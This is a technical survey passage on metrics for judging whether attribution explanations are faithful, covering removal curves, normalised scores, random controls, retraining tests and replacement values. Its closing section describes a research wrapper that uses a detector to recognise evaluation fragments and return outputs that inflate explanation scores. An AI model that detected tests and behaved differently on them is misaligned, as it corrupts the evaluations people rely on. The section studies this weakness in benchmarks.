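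$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\bigr]$$

where $r_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ features in the chosen order. If the order runs from the highest attribution to the lowest, the result is a form of comprehensiveness and should be high. Running the order backwards gives a form of sufficiency, which should be low.

Image researchers more often use the two scores from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as pixels are removed, most important first. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as pixels are restored to a blurred image, most important first, and a larger area is better. Deletion gives much the same information as AOPC with the sign reversed, because it measures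 how much of the output remains rather than how much has been lost.

Three rankings of the words in "great superb film" show how the curves behave. The areas come from joining the points with straight lines.

| Ranking, highest first | AOPC (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, film | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| great, film, superb | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
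| film, great, superb | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The ranking that puts "film" second gets the same deletion score as the one that puts "film" first, and the same insertion score as the correct ranking. So using curves instead of single cuts doesn't fix the weakness that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have with redundant words.

The number of words removed at each step also matters. Removing two at a time would immediately show the joint effect of "great" and "superb", but would no longer show which of the two the method had ranked higher.

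With images, the two curves also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out the important regions sharply score better on deletion, whereas more spread-out maps score better on insertion because the extra pixels add useful secondary information. The paper uses this difference to explain why the RISE attribution method did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. If a paper reports only one curve, its results may therefore reflect that curve's bias towards sharp or diffuse maps.

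Some models have no single class probability to track. An object detector outputs boxes as well as labels, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures the similarity between the original detection and the detector's output on the partly masked image. The choice of substitute measure can also affect the score.

### When a score of 0.25 is good

In the three-word example, the best possible ranking has an AOPC of only 0.67, and the worst still gets 0.33. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that these limits depend on the model, so a raw score alone is a poor measure of the highlight.

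They begin with two linear models that each take four features and output 1 when all four are present:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

For a linear model, the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the features of $f_1$ in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both attributions are correct, and the scores differ only because $f_2$ concentrates its weight on fewer features.

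How features combine matters even more. Edin and colleagues compare a model made of either-or pairs, like "great" and "superb", with one whose pairs work only when both members are present:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

With all four features present, AOPC can range from 0.325 to 0.6 for $f_3$ and from 0.65 to 0.925 for $f_4$, so even the worst ranking for $f_4$ scores higher than the best ranking for $f_3$.

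Trained networks differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best attainable for the RoBERTa model but mediocre for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such scores across models without accounting for the different limits.

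Their correction rescales each score between its limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, which is impractical beyond about a dozen words. A beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step, took about ten minutes for a 512-token input on a data-centre graphics processor. For one dataset of news articles, the beam had to be 200 times wider than for the others before the limits stopped changing.

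Rescaling changed the order of the models much more than the order of the methods within a model. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between raw and rescaled sufficiency was 0.97 for methods and 0.47 for models. Raw scores are probably enough for choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one classifier, but a claim that one classifier has more faithful explanations than another needs rescaled scores. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports a related problem. Scores for passages marked by people varied greatly between models and between classes, and weren't necessarily good.

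### Random highlights as a control

A reference point that takes less computation is a highlight of the same size with randomly chosen words. The three-word review shows why the size has to match. A random one-word highlight has an average sufficiency of 0.33, because it picks "film" a third of the time. A random two-word highlight always contains "great" or "superb", so its sufficiency is a perfect 0. A method that scores 0 with two words has therefore done no better than chance.

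DeYoung and colleagues included this control, averaging over ten random rankings. The results below come from BERT combined with an LSTM on three of their datasets. In FEVER, the model must decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim, and in e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair lists average comprehensiveness, then average sufficiency.

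| Method | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

On film reviews, all three methods clearly beat random highlights. On FEVER, attention's sufficiency of 0.122 is close to its 0.097 on film reviews, but random highlights also get 0.122. On e-SNLI, attention does worse than random highlights on sufficiency. Only LIME clearly beats random highlights on both scores in all three datasets.

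The control also shows when the model leaves little to explain. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, where the classifier performed poorly, comprehensiveness ranged from −0.002 for attention to 0.046 for the gradient, with random highlights at −0.001. Differences this small are weak grounds for preferring a method. The spread of the random scores would help in judging them, but the random score is an average over ten runs, which doesn't show the spread.

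### Models that write text

Unlike a sentiment classifier, which gives one answer, a language model writes its answer one token at a time. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) explains that each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain a single token. The usual way to explain a longer passage is to add up the prompt's attribution scores for each token in the passage.

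This sum leaves out indirect influence through text the model has already written. Suppose a prompt gives the price of a ticket and asks for the cost of four. The model calculates "24", then repeats it as its final answer. If direct attribution for the final "24" assigns 0.8 to the earlier "24" and 0.2 to the wording of the question, the ticket price receives zero. Walker and Ewetz trace influence backwards through the generated tokens, which would reassign the 0.8 to the numbers in the prompt.

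Removal scores face the same issue. If an evaluator deletes the price from the prompt but leaves the model's written reasoning in place, the final answer may hardly change. If the model has to write its reasoning again, the answer probably will change. The evaluator has to decide which of these effects the score should measure. Some closed commercial models also don't provide token probabilities, so the evaluator can't calculate the change in the model's confidence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) responds to this by training a separate model on observed prompts and responses, and using it to attribute sentences of the output to sentences of the prompt.

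For models whose probabilities are available, Zhao and Shan proposed a pair of scores in 2024 that use the full range of attribution values and need no cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out the procedure before criticising it:

1. Scale the attributions so that each token $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1.
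2. Keep each token with probability $s_i$, and replace its vector with zeros otherwise. Call the result $X'$.
3. Make a second copy, $\bar X'$, that keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$, so that important tokens tend to vanish.
4. Measure how far each copy moves the model's probabilities for the next token.

The distance in the last step is the Hellinger distance, $\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i})^2}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Writing $\Delta$ for the distance from the original output and $\Delta_0$ for its value when every token is zero,

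$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{X'})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\bar X'}}{\Delta_0}$$

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Higher values are better for both, whereas lower values are better for ordinary sufficiency. When the output is a label, Huang and Chan score the label word. For longer outputs, they score every fifth generated token and average the results.

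### Comparing methods at the same amount of retained text

The expected share of tokens that survive in $X'$ is the average of the scores $s_i$. Huang and Chan object to this because a method that assigns larger scores keeps more of the text when testing sufficiency and deletes more of it when testing comprehensiveness. The method can therefore improve on both measures without identifying which tokens matter.

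Suppose a language model writes "Positive" with certainty if its input contains "great" or "superb", and "Negative" with certainty otherwise. For an input containing "great", "superb" and "film", an accurate attribution gives "great" and "superb" 0.5 each and "film" 0, while a useless one gives all three words 0.9.

| Attribution | Scores for great, superb, film | Average score | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
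|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, original | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Useless, original | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Accurate, adjusted | 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Useless, adjusted | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The expected Soft-NS is the chance that at least one of the two sentiment words survives, and the expected Soft-NC is the chance that both disappear. On the original scores, the useless attribution wins easily. The adjusted rows apply Huang and Chan's correction, which raises every score to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

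$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. With $\pi = 0.3$, the accurate attribution needs a power of about 1.15 and the useless one a power of about 11.4. The ranking of the words within each attribution stays the same, but the accurate one now does better on both scores. Huang and Chan repeat this for every $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and take the area under the resulting curve.

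The correction overturned the sufficiency ranking on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Value Zeroing scores a token by zeroing its internal representation and measuring the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method, combines gradients with attention. The corrected score is an area, so the score columns can be compared only by how they order the methods.

| Method | Expected tokens kept, original | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, corrected |
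|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

Random scores ranked second under the original measure, so it should not have been used to rank methods. They kept 80 tokens on average, ten times as many as Value Zeroing. After the correction, random scores fell to last place, while attention rose from seventh to first and Value Zeroing rose from last to second.

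The corrected comprehensiveness score is less reassuring. On the same reviews and model, random attributions scored 0.412, higher than integrated gradients (0.410), DeepLIFT (0.404), gradient × input (0.402) and the plain gradient (0.399). With Mistral-7B on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random attributions scored better than every method.

Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on Llama its lead comes from one question-answering dataset, BoolQ, where the scores run from about 1.6 to 2.4 while scores on the other four stay below 1. Without BoolQ, it would rank fourth of nine on Llama. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, which may have given it an advantage.

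Huang and Chan also note that attributions outperformed random ones only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. A highlight usually covers the top few per cent of the words, far below that level. They can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context than a few words provide.

Their deletion and insertion tests offer some evidence against the more pessimistic reading. These tests remove or restore 5% of the tokens at a time and track how often the predicted label flips. A better ranking gives a larger area under the curve for deletion and a smaller one for insertion, the reverse of Petsiuk and colleagues' convention. Averaged over three classification datasets with Llama, the insertion area was 0.213 for random rankings, 0.152 for attention and 0.142 for DeepLIFT. Both methods' rankings therefore contain information about which words the model needs, although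 masking tokens at random in proportion to their scores makes that information hard to see.

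## Correcting for the unnatural inputs that removal creates

A removal test assumes that confidence falls because the model has lost information it was using. Confidence can also fall because a photograph full of grey squares, or a review with most of its words missing, resembles nothing in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour in photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures. A network that classified 76.68% of the intact pictures correctly got 0.5% of the altered ones right. A new network of the same design, trained on pictures altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it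 had never seen such pictures, so even a poor ranking of the pixels would have seemed to find important ones.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the cause of the first network's failure is in one sense clear, since the pixels changed and the output changed with them. They argue that the real problem is what determines the output on an unfamiliar input. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate single words as positive or negative, then tests a highlight by replacing the word with a mask token. Every input becomes the same lone mask token, and training never taught the classifier what to output for it, so the output depends on the random starting weights and the training settings. If that output is 0.90 positive after one training run and 0.20 after another, the word "great", with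 a confidence of 0.95 in both, gets a comprehensiveness of 0.05 or 0.75. A reader expects that score to reflect what the classifier learned about "great".

### What to put in place of a removed feature

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the replacement value matters by scoring more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 11 replacement values. These included added noise, single colours, local blurring or shuffling of pixels, and versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed with the replacement value.

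The best deletion order can depend on how features are removed even with a linear model, where no input is unnatural. Take $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (6, 1), where the output is 9. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3, so the best order starts with $x_1$. Gradient-times-input gives that order. Now suppose removal instead lowers a feature by a random amount that averages 0.5. The output then falls on average by 0.5 for $x_1$ and by 1.5 for $x_2$, so the best order starts with $x_2$, which is the order the plain gradient gives.

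Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, RISE and leave-one-out are optimal when removed features are replaced with zero. They say that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, are optimal when the replacement is uniform noise. Strictly, the gradient's order should be reversed, because their noise lies between 0 and 1 and so raises the features, but the best order under noise still depends only on the weights. Each replacement value defines what it means for a feature to be absent, and it favours methods that use the same definition.

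Insertion scores ranked the methods much more consistently on the ResNet-50, but apparently for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the average insertion score came from steps where the images were far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from steps where they were fairly close. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so it rewards whichever method brings the image close to the training data fastest.

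A replacement value should remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. The fixed values that Picard and colleagues tried traded one goal against the other, and the network confidently assigned a class to most images made entirely of replacement values. Filling the gap with a generative model causes a different problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map ranks the snow first. But when the snow is removed, the generator paints it back in to match the rest of the scene, so the classifier's output hardly changes and the correct map looks wrong.

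They propose searching, separately for each model, for an image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. Replacing pixels with those from this image removed more information and kept the inputs closer to the training data than replacing them with fixed values did. The search may not find the best such image, and a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

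### Retraining on the altered data

Evaluators can train networks to expect the replacement value instead of looking for a harmless one. Hooker and colleagues do this in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. They then train five networks from scratch on the altered images and measure accuracy on the altered test set. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, because the new networks can't find the removed information elsewhere. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. Together, the tests used 540 altered datasets made from three image collections, with five networks trained on each, which is more computation than many evaluators can manage.

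The ImageNet accuracies below include results for two controls that don't use the model, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
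|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Hooker and colleagues drew their conclusions from the removal test, where the three basic methods do worse than random, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are far better. The other column nearly reverses this ranking, with VarGrad ten points below random and integrated gradients seven points above it. The researchers preferred removal because it separated the methods more widely, but that isn't evidence that its ranking is right.

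### Whether the retrained model is still the one being explained

The main objection to ROAR is that it computes attributions for one network but measures accuracy on other, retrained networks. *GANMEX* (2020) briefly makes the same objection, that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular model.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but reply that the results are still informative. If accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, either the pixels didn't matter or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. They expect such duplicated information to cause a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is removed, which is one reason for testing several levels of removal.

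This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "great" and "superb", and the classifier relies only on "great". A highlight on "great" is correct. But after "great" is deleted and the classifier is retrained, the new classifier learns to use "superb" and accuracy doesn't change, so the correct highlight looks worthless. Deleting more words would eventually reveal that the two words are redundant, but not which one the original classifier used.

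Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has the same weakness. They trained a linear model on 16 features, only four of which contain a signal about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the other 12 first. Accuracy dropped early without retraining but held with retraining until those 12 were gone, so they conclude that the early drop was misleading. But all 16 features also contain a shared noise term. A linear model can use the 12 features to subtract this noise from the other four, just as a model given $x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}$ and $x_2 = \text{noise}$ would compute $x_1 - x_2$. Deleting the 12 features hurt the original model partly because it was using them. The retrained model stayed accurate because it could cancel the noise by combining the four that remained.

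ROAR therefore tests whether a method finds information that the task requires. Someone auditing a loan model usually wants to know instead what that particular model used for one applicant at a time, but Hase and colleagues note that ROAR can only score large sets of explanations together.

### Negative scores in the retraining test

In their AAAI paper *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue that respectable methods do worse than random under ROAR because of the order of removal. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores remain until the end, even though they can be highly informative.

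A pixel can get a negative score for an object even when it raises the network's raw score for that object. Suppose a patch of feathers raises the raw score for "kite" by 1 and the raw score for "eagle" by 2. If these are the only two classes and their raw scores started equal, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the feathers get a negative attribution for "kite". Once ROAR has removed the positive pixels from the kite pictures, a retrained network can recognise kites by the feathers that remain. Accuracy then stays high, and the attribution method wrongly appears to be at fault.

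Removing pixels in order of absolute score is the simplest correction. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so the attribution method no longer has to find every informative pixel. They also fine-tune the model instead of retraining it from scratch, and the version that needs the least compute adjusts only the final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves the rest of the original network unchanged, which partly answers the objection that ROAR scores a different model.

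The main score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. A random ranking should score about 0. CIFAR10 and STL10, like MNIST, are collections of small images, and SwinT is a transformer for images. Smoothed integrated gradients adds noise to the points along the path from the baseline.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 | STL10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, SwinT |
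|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | | | | 30.1 | 30.1 |

On the three small datasets, Cai and colleagues first reproduced the earlier finding that the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all do worse than random under ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed. Under the keep-based tests, integrated gradients ranked first every time. This fits the second column of Hooker and colleagues' results, where integrated gradients also beat random.

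However, the validation is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds, and they treat its win as evidence that the test works. They also remove pixels by setting them to the baseline that integrated gradients uses. They defend this as the proper meaning of absence, but it may favour the method in the way Picard and colleagues describe. When integrated gradients did very badly on SwinT, they looked for the fault in the method rather than in the test. They suggest cancellation as one possible cause. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 0 all along the straight path, so both features score 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. This explanation is plausible because the smoothed version, whose noise takes it off the straight path, recovered.

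The sign problem probably doesn't explain all of the ROAR results either. Hooker and colleagues had already tried squaring the scores, so that pixels with large negative scores were among the first removed. The basic methods then did slightly better than random. This suggests that signs explain why these methods had done worse than random, but most of the gap between them and VarGrad remains unexplained.

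### Replacement values that are harder to spot

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) addressed the conflict between evaluations that remove the most important pixels first and those that remove the least important first. If every removed pixel is replaced with the same colour, a retrained network can easily detect which pixels are gone, and the shape of the gap can itself reveal the class. They therefore wanted replacement pixels that are hard to distinguish from the rest of the image.

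Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Missing pixels often border each other, so ROAD solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averaging.

Rong and colleagues used rank correlation to compare the rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR10. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

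| Rankings compared | Single colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same two orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it. Evaluating one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. ROAD therefore scores the original network, which avoids the objection to ROAR. However, it removes less information, because averaging neighbouring pixels preserves much of the picture when the gaps are small. Two removal orders can also produce the same wrong ranking.

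Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. They processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. Across three image datasets, blurrier masks tended to get better scores, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD. This bias may explain part of VarGrad's advantage, because Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

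### Training the model to expect gaps

If the people who build a model also plan to test its explanations, they can train it from the start on inputs with missing features. Hase and colleagues do this for text classifiers. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. The classifier learns what to output for heavily cut texts, so an evaluator can score a single highlight on the same model that people will use. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Hase and colleagues don't claim that this removes all influence of the random starting weights.

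In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), a similar procedure applied to RoBERTa caused no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that the masked texts were no longer off-distribution. Developers can also build masking into a language model's original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this for an eight-billion-parameter model from their company, Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Training hides each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1, so the model sees texts with every degree of masking and learns to treat a mask as missing information.

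None of this helps with a finished model that wasn't trained on gaps. For that case, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps. The gaps don't depend on any attribution method, so one copy serves for all the methods under comparison and can't learn to read the label from the pattern of one method's highlights. During the test, they delete a random part of the highlight and never remove more of the input than the copy saw missing in fine-tuning. For an input with $N$ features and a highlight of $s$, the number they delete is

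$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta N)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the highlight to delete and $\beta$ is the largest share of the input missing in fine-tuning. Take a 200-token review with a 60-token highlight, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Half the highlight would be 30 tokens, but the cap allows only 20. The score is the accuracy on intact inputs minus the average accuracy over such random deletions. A second score deletes tokens outside the highlight under the same cap.

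Zheng and colleagues made progressively worse versions of an attribution method by adding random errors, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their score recovered this ranking better than earlier removal scores did on images, text and time series. The ordinary score sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth. Recovering a known ranking is stronger evidence than agreement between two scores, though recognising added noise is easier than choosing between two methods that fail in different ways.

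The cap keeps inputs familiar, but it makes the problem with redundant words worse. In the two-word review, half of the correct highlight is one redundant word, so the highlight scores 0.

### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares the effects of four ways of hiding image patches from a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches, and the researchers deleted these in the order given by several attribution methods. Two of the hiding methods replaced the patch with black or white, intensities outside the range of any test scan. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer so that the rest of the computation never receives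 it.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes. A lower area is better. Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
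| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all four methods score about the same as random deletion, but with attention masking they clearly beat it. The random row suggests that black patches lower the classifier's confidence so much, wherever they fall, that a good ranking can lower it only a little more. An evaluator who used only black patches might conclude that none of the maps contained information about the classifier.

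Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which swap places by margins well inside the 95% confidence intervals. The replacement clearly affects whether the methods can be told apart from chance. Attention masking leaves the remaining patches untouched, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a transformer may still produce odd outputs for scans with missing patches if it wasn't trained on any. The study also covers only one classifier, which was right on 57% of 116 test samples.

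Even with the replacement fixed, the comparison depended on whether the explanations were specific to a class. Grad-CAM explains a particular class, whereas plain attention maps are the same for every class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. Much of its lead over attention had come from being specific to a class.

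## How scores rise while the explanations stay the same

A model's strange outputs on cut-up inputs are usually an accident of its training, but its owner can also produce them on purpose. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this to bring comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores close to their best possible values, while the model kept making the same predictions on whole texts, generally with the same highlights. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

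### A model that detects the test

The method wraps an ordinary classifier in extra code. The fragments that an evaluator tests, the highlight alone and the text without it, don't look much like normal prose, so the wrapper includes a second BERT model, the case detector, to recognize them. The detector sorts each input as a whole text, the highlight for a particular label, or the remainder after that highlight is removed. With two labels there are five cases. The detector's training data comes from running the attribution method on every training text and saving the whole text, the highlight and the remainder. Each pairing of a classifier with an attribution method needs its own detector.

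The output depends on the case:

1. For a whole text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output.
2. For a highlight, it returns a confidence of 1 in the label that the highlight belongs to.
3. For a remainder, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label and 1 in another.

Hsia and colleagues illustrate this with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." Removing the highlighted words, "like" and "acting is great", leaves "I this movie. The". The table combines their original figures with the sufficiency example they added in the 2024 conference version. They define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so the signs of its values are reversed here and below.

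| | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the whole review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence on the highlight alone | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Confidence on the remainder | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 |

No wrapper could do better. Let $c$ be the confidence on the whole text. Every confidence lies between 0 and 1, so

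$$\text{comprehensiveness} = c - m(x \setminus r)_j \le c, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = c - m(r)_j \ge c - 1$$

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels $c$ and leaves $m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$, which is at most 1. The wrapped classifier reaches all three limits in the example. A more confident classifier has more room to improve its comprehensiveness and less to improve its sufficiency. At $c = 0.97$, comprehensiveness can be at most 0.97 and sufficiency can be no lower than −0.03.

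The experiment used ERASER datasets and highlighted the top 10% of each text. These are the results for film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
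| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

The F1 score, a measure of how well the classifier performs, stayed at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. On MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset, it fell from 71.4 to 70.3 with attention, presumably because the detector mistook some whole texts for fragments. Detector errors also keep the scores below their limits. On BoolQ, the gap between the two scores reached 1.00 with LIME, whose detector was right 99.8% of the time, but 0.75 with attention, whose detector was right 91.8% of the time.

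The evidence is much stronger for comprehensiveness than for sufficiency. On film reviews, sufficiency barely changed, and a chart in the paper shows the wrapped model's confidence on highlights as 100%, which doesn't fit a sufficiency of 0.09. Hsia and colleagues also argue that random highlights with the wrapper outscore real methods without it. But their results for random highlights are identical on film reviews and BoolQ, except for the F1 score. This looks like a copying error, so the claim needs checking.

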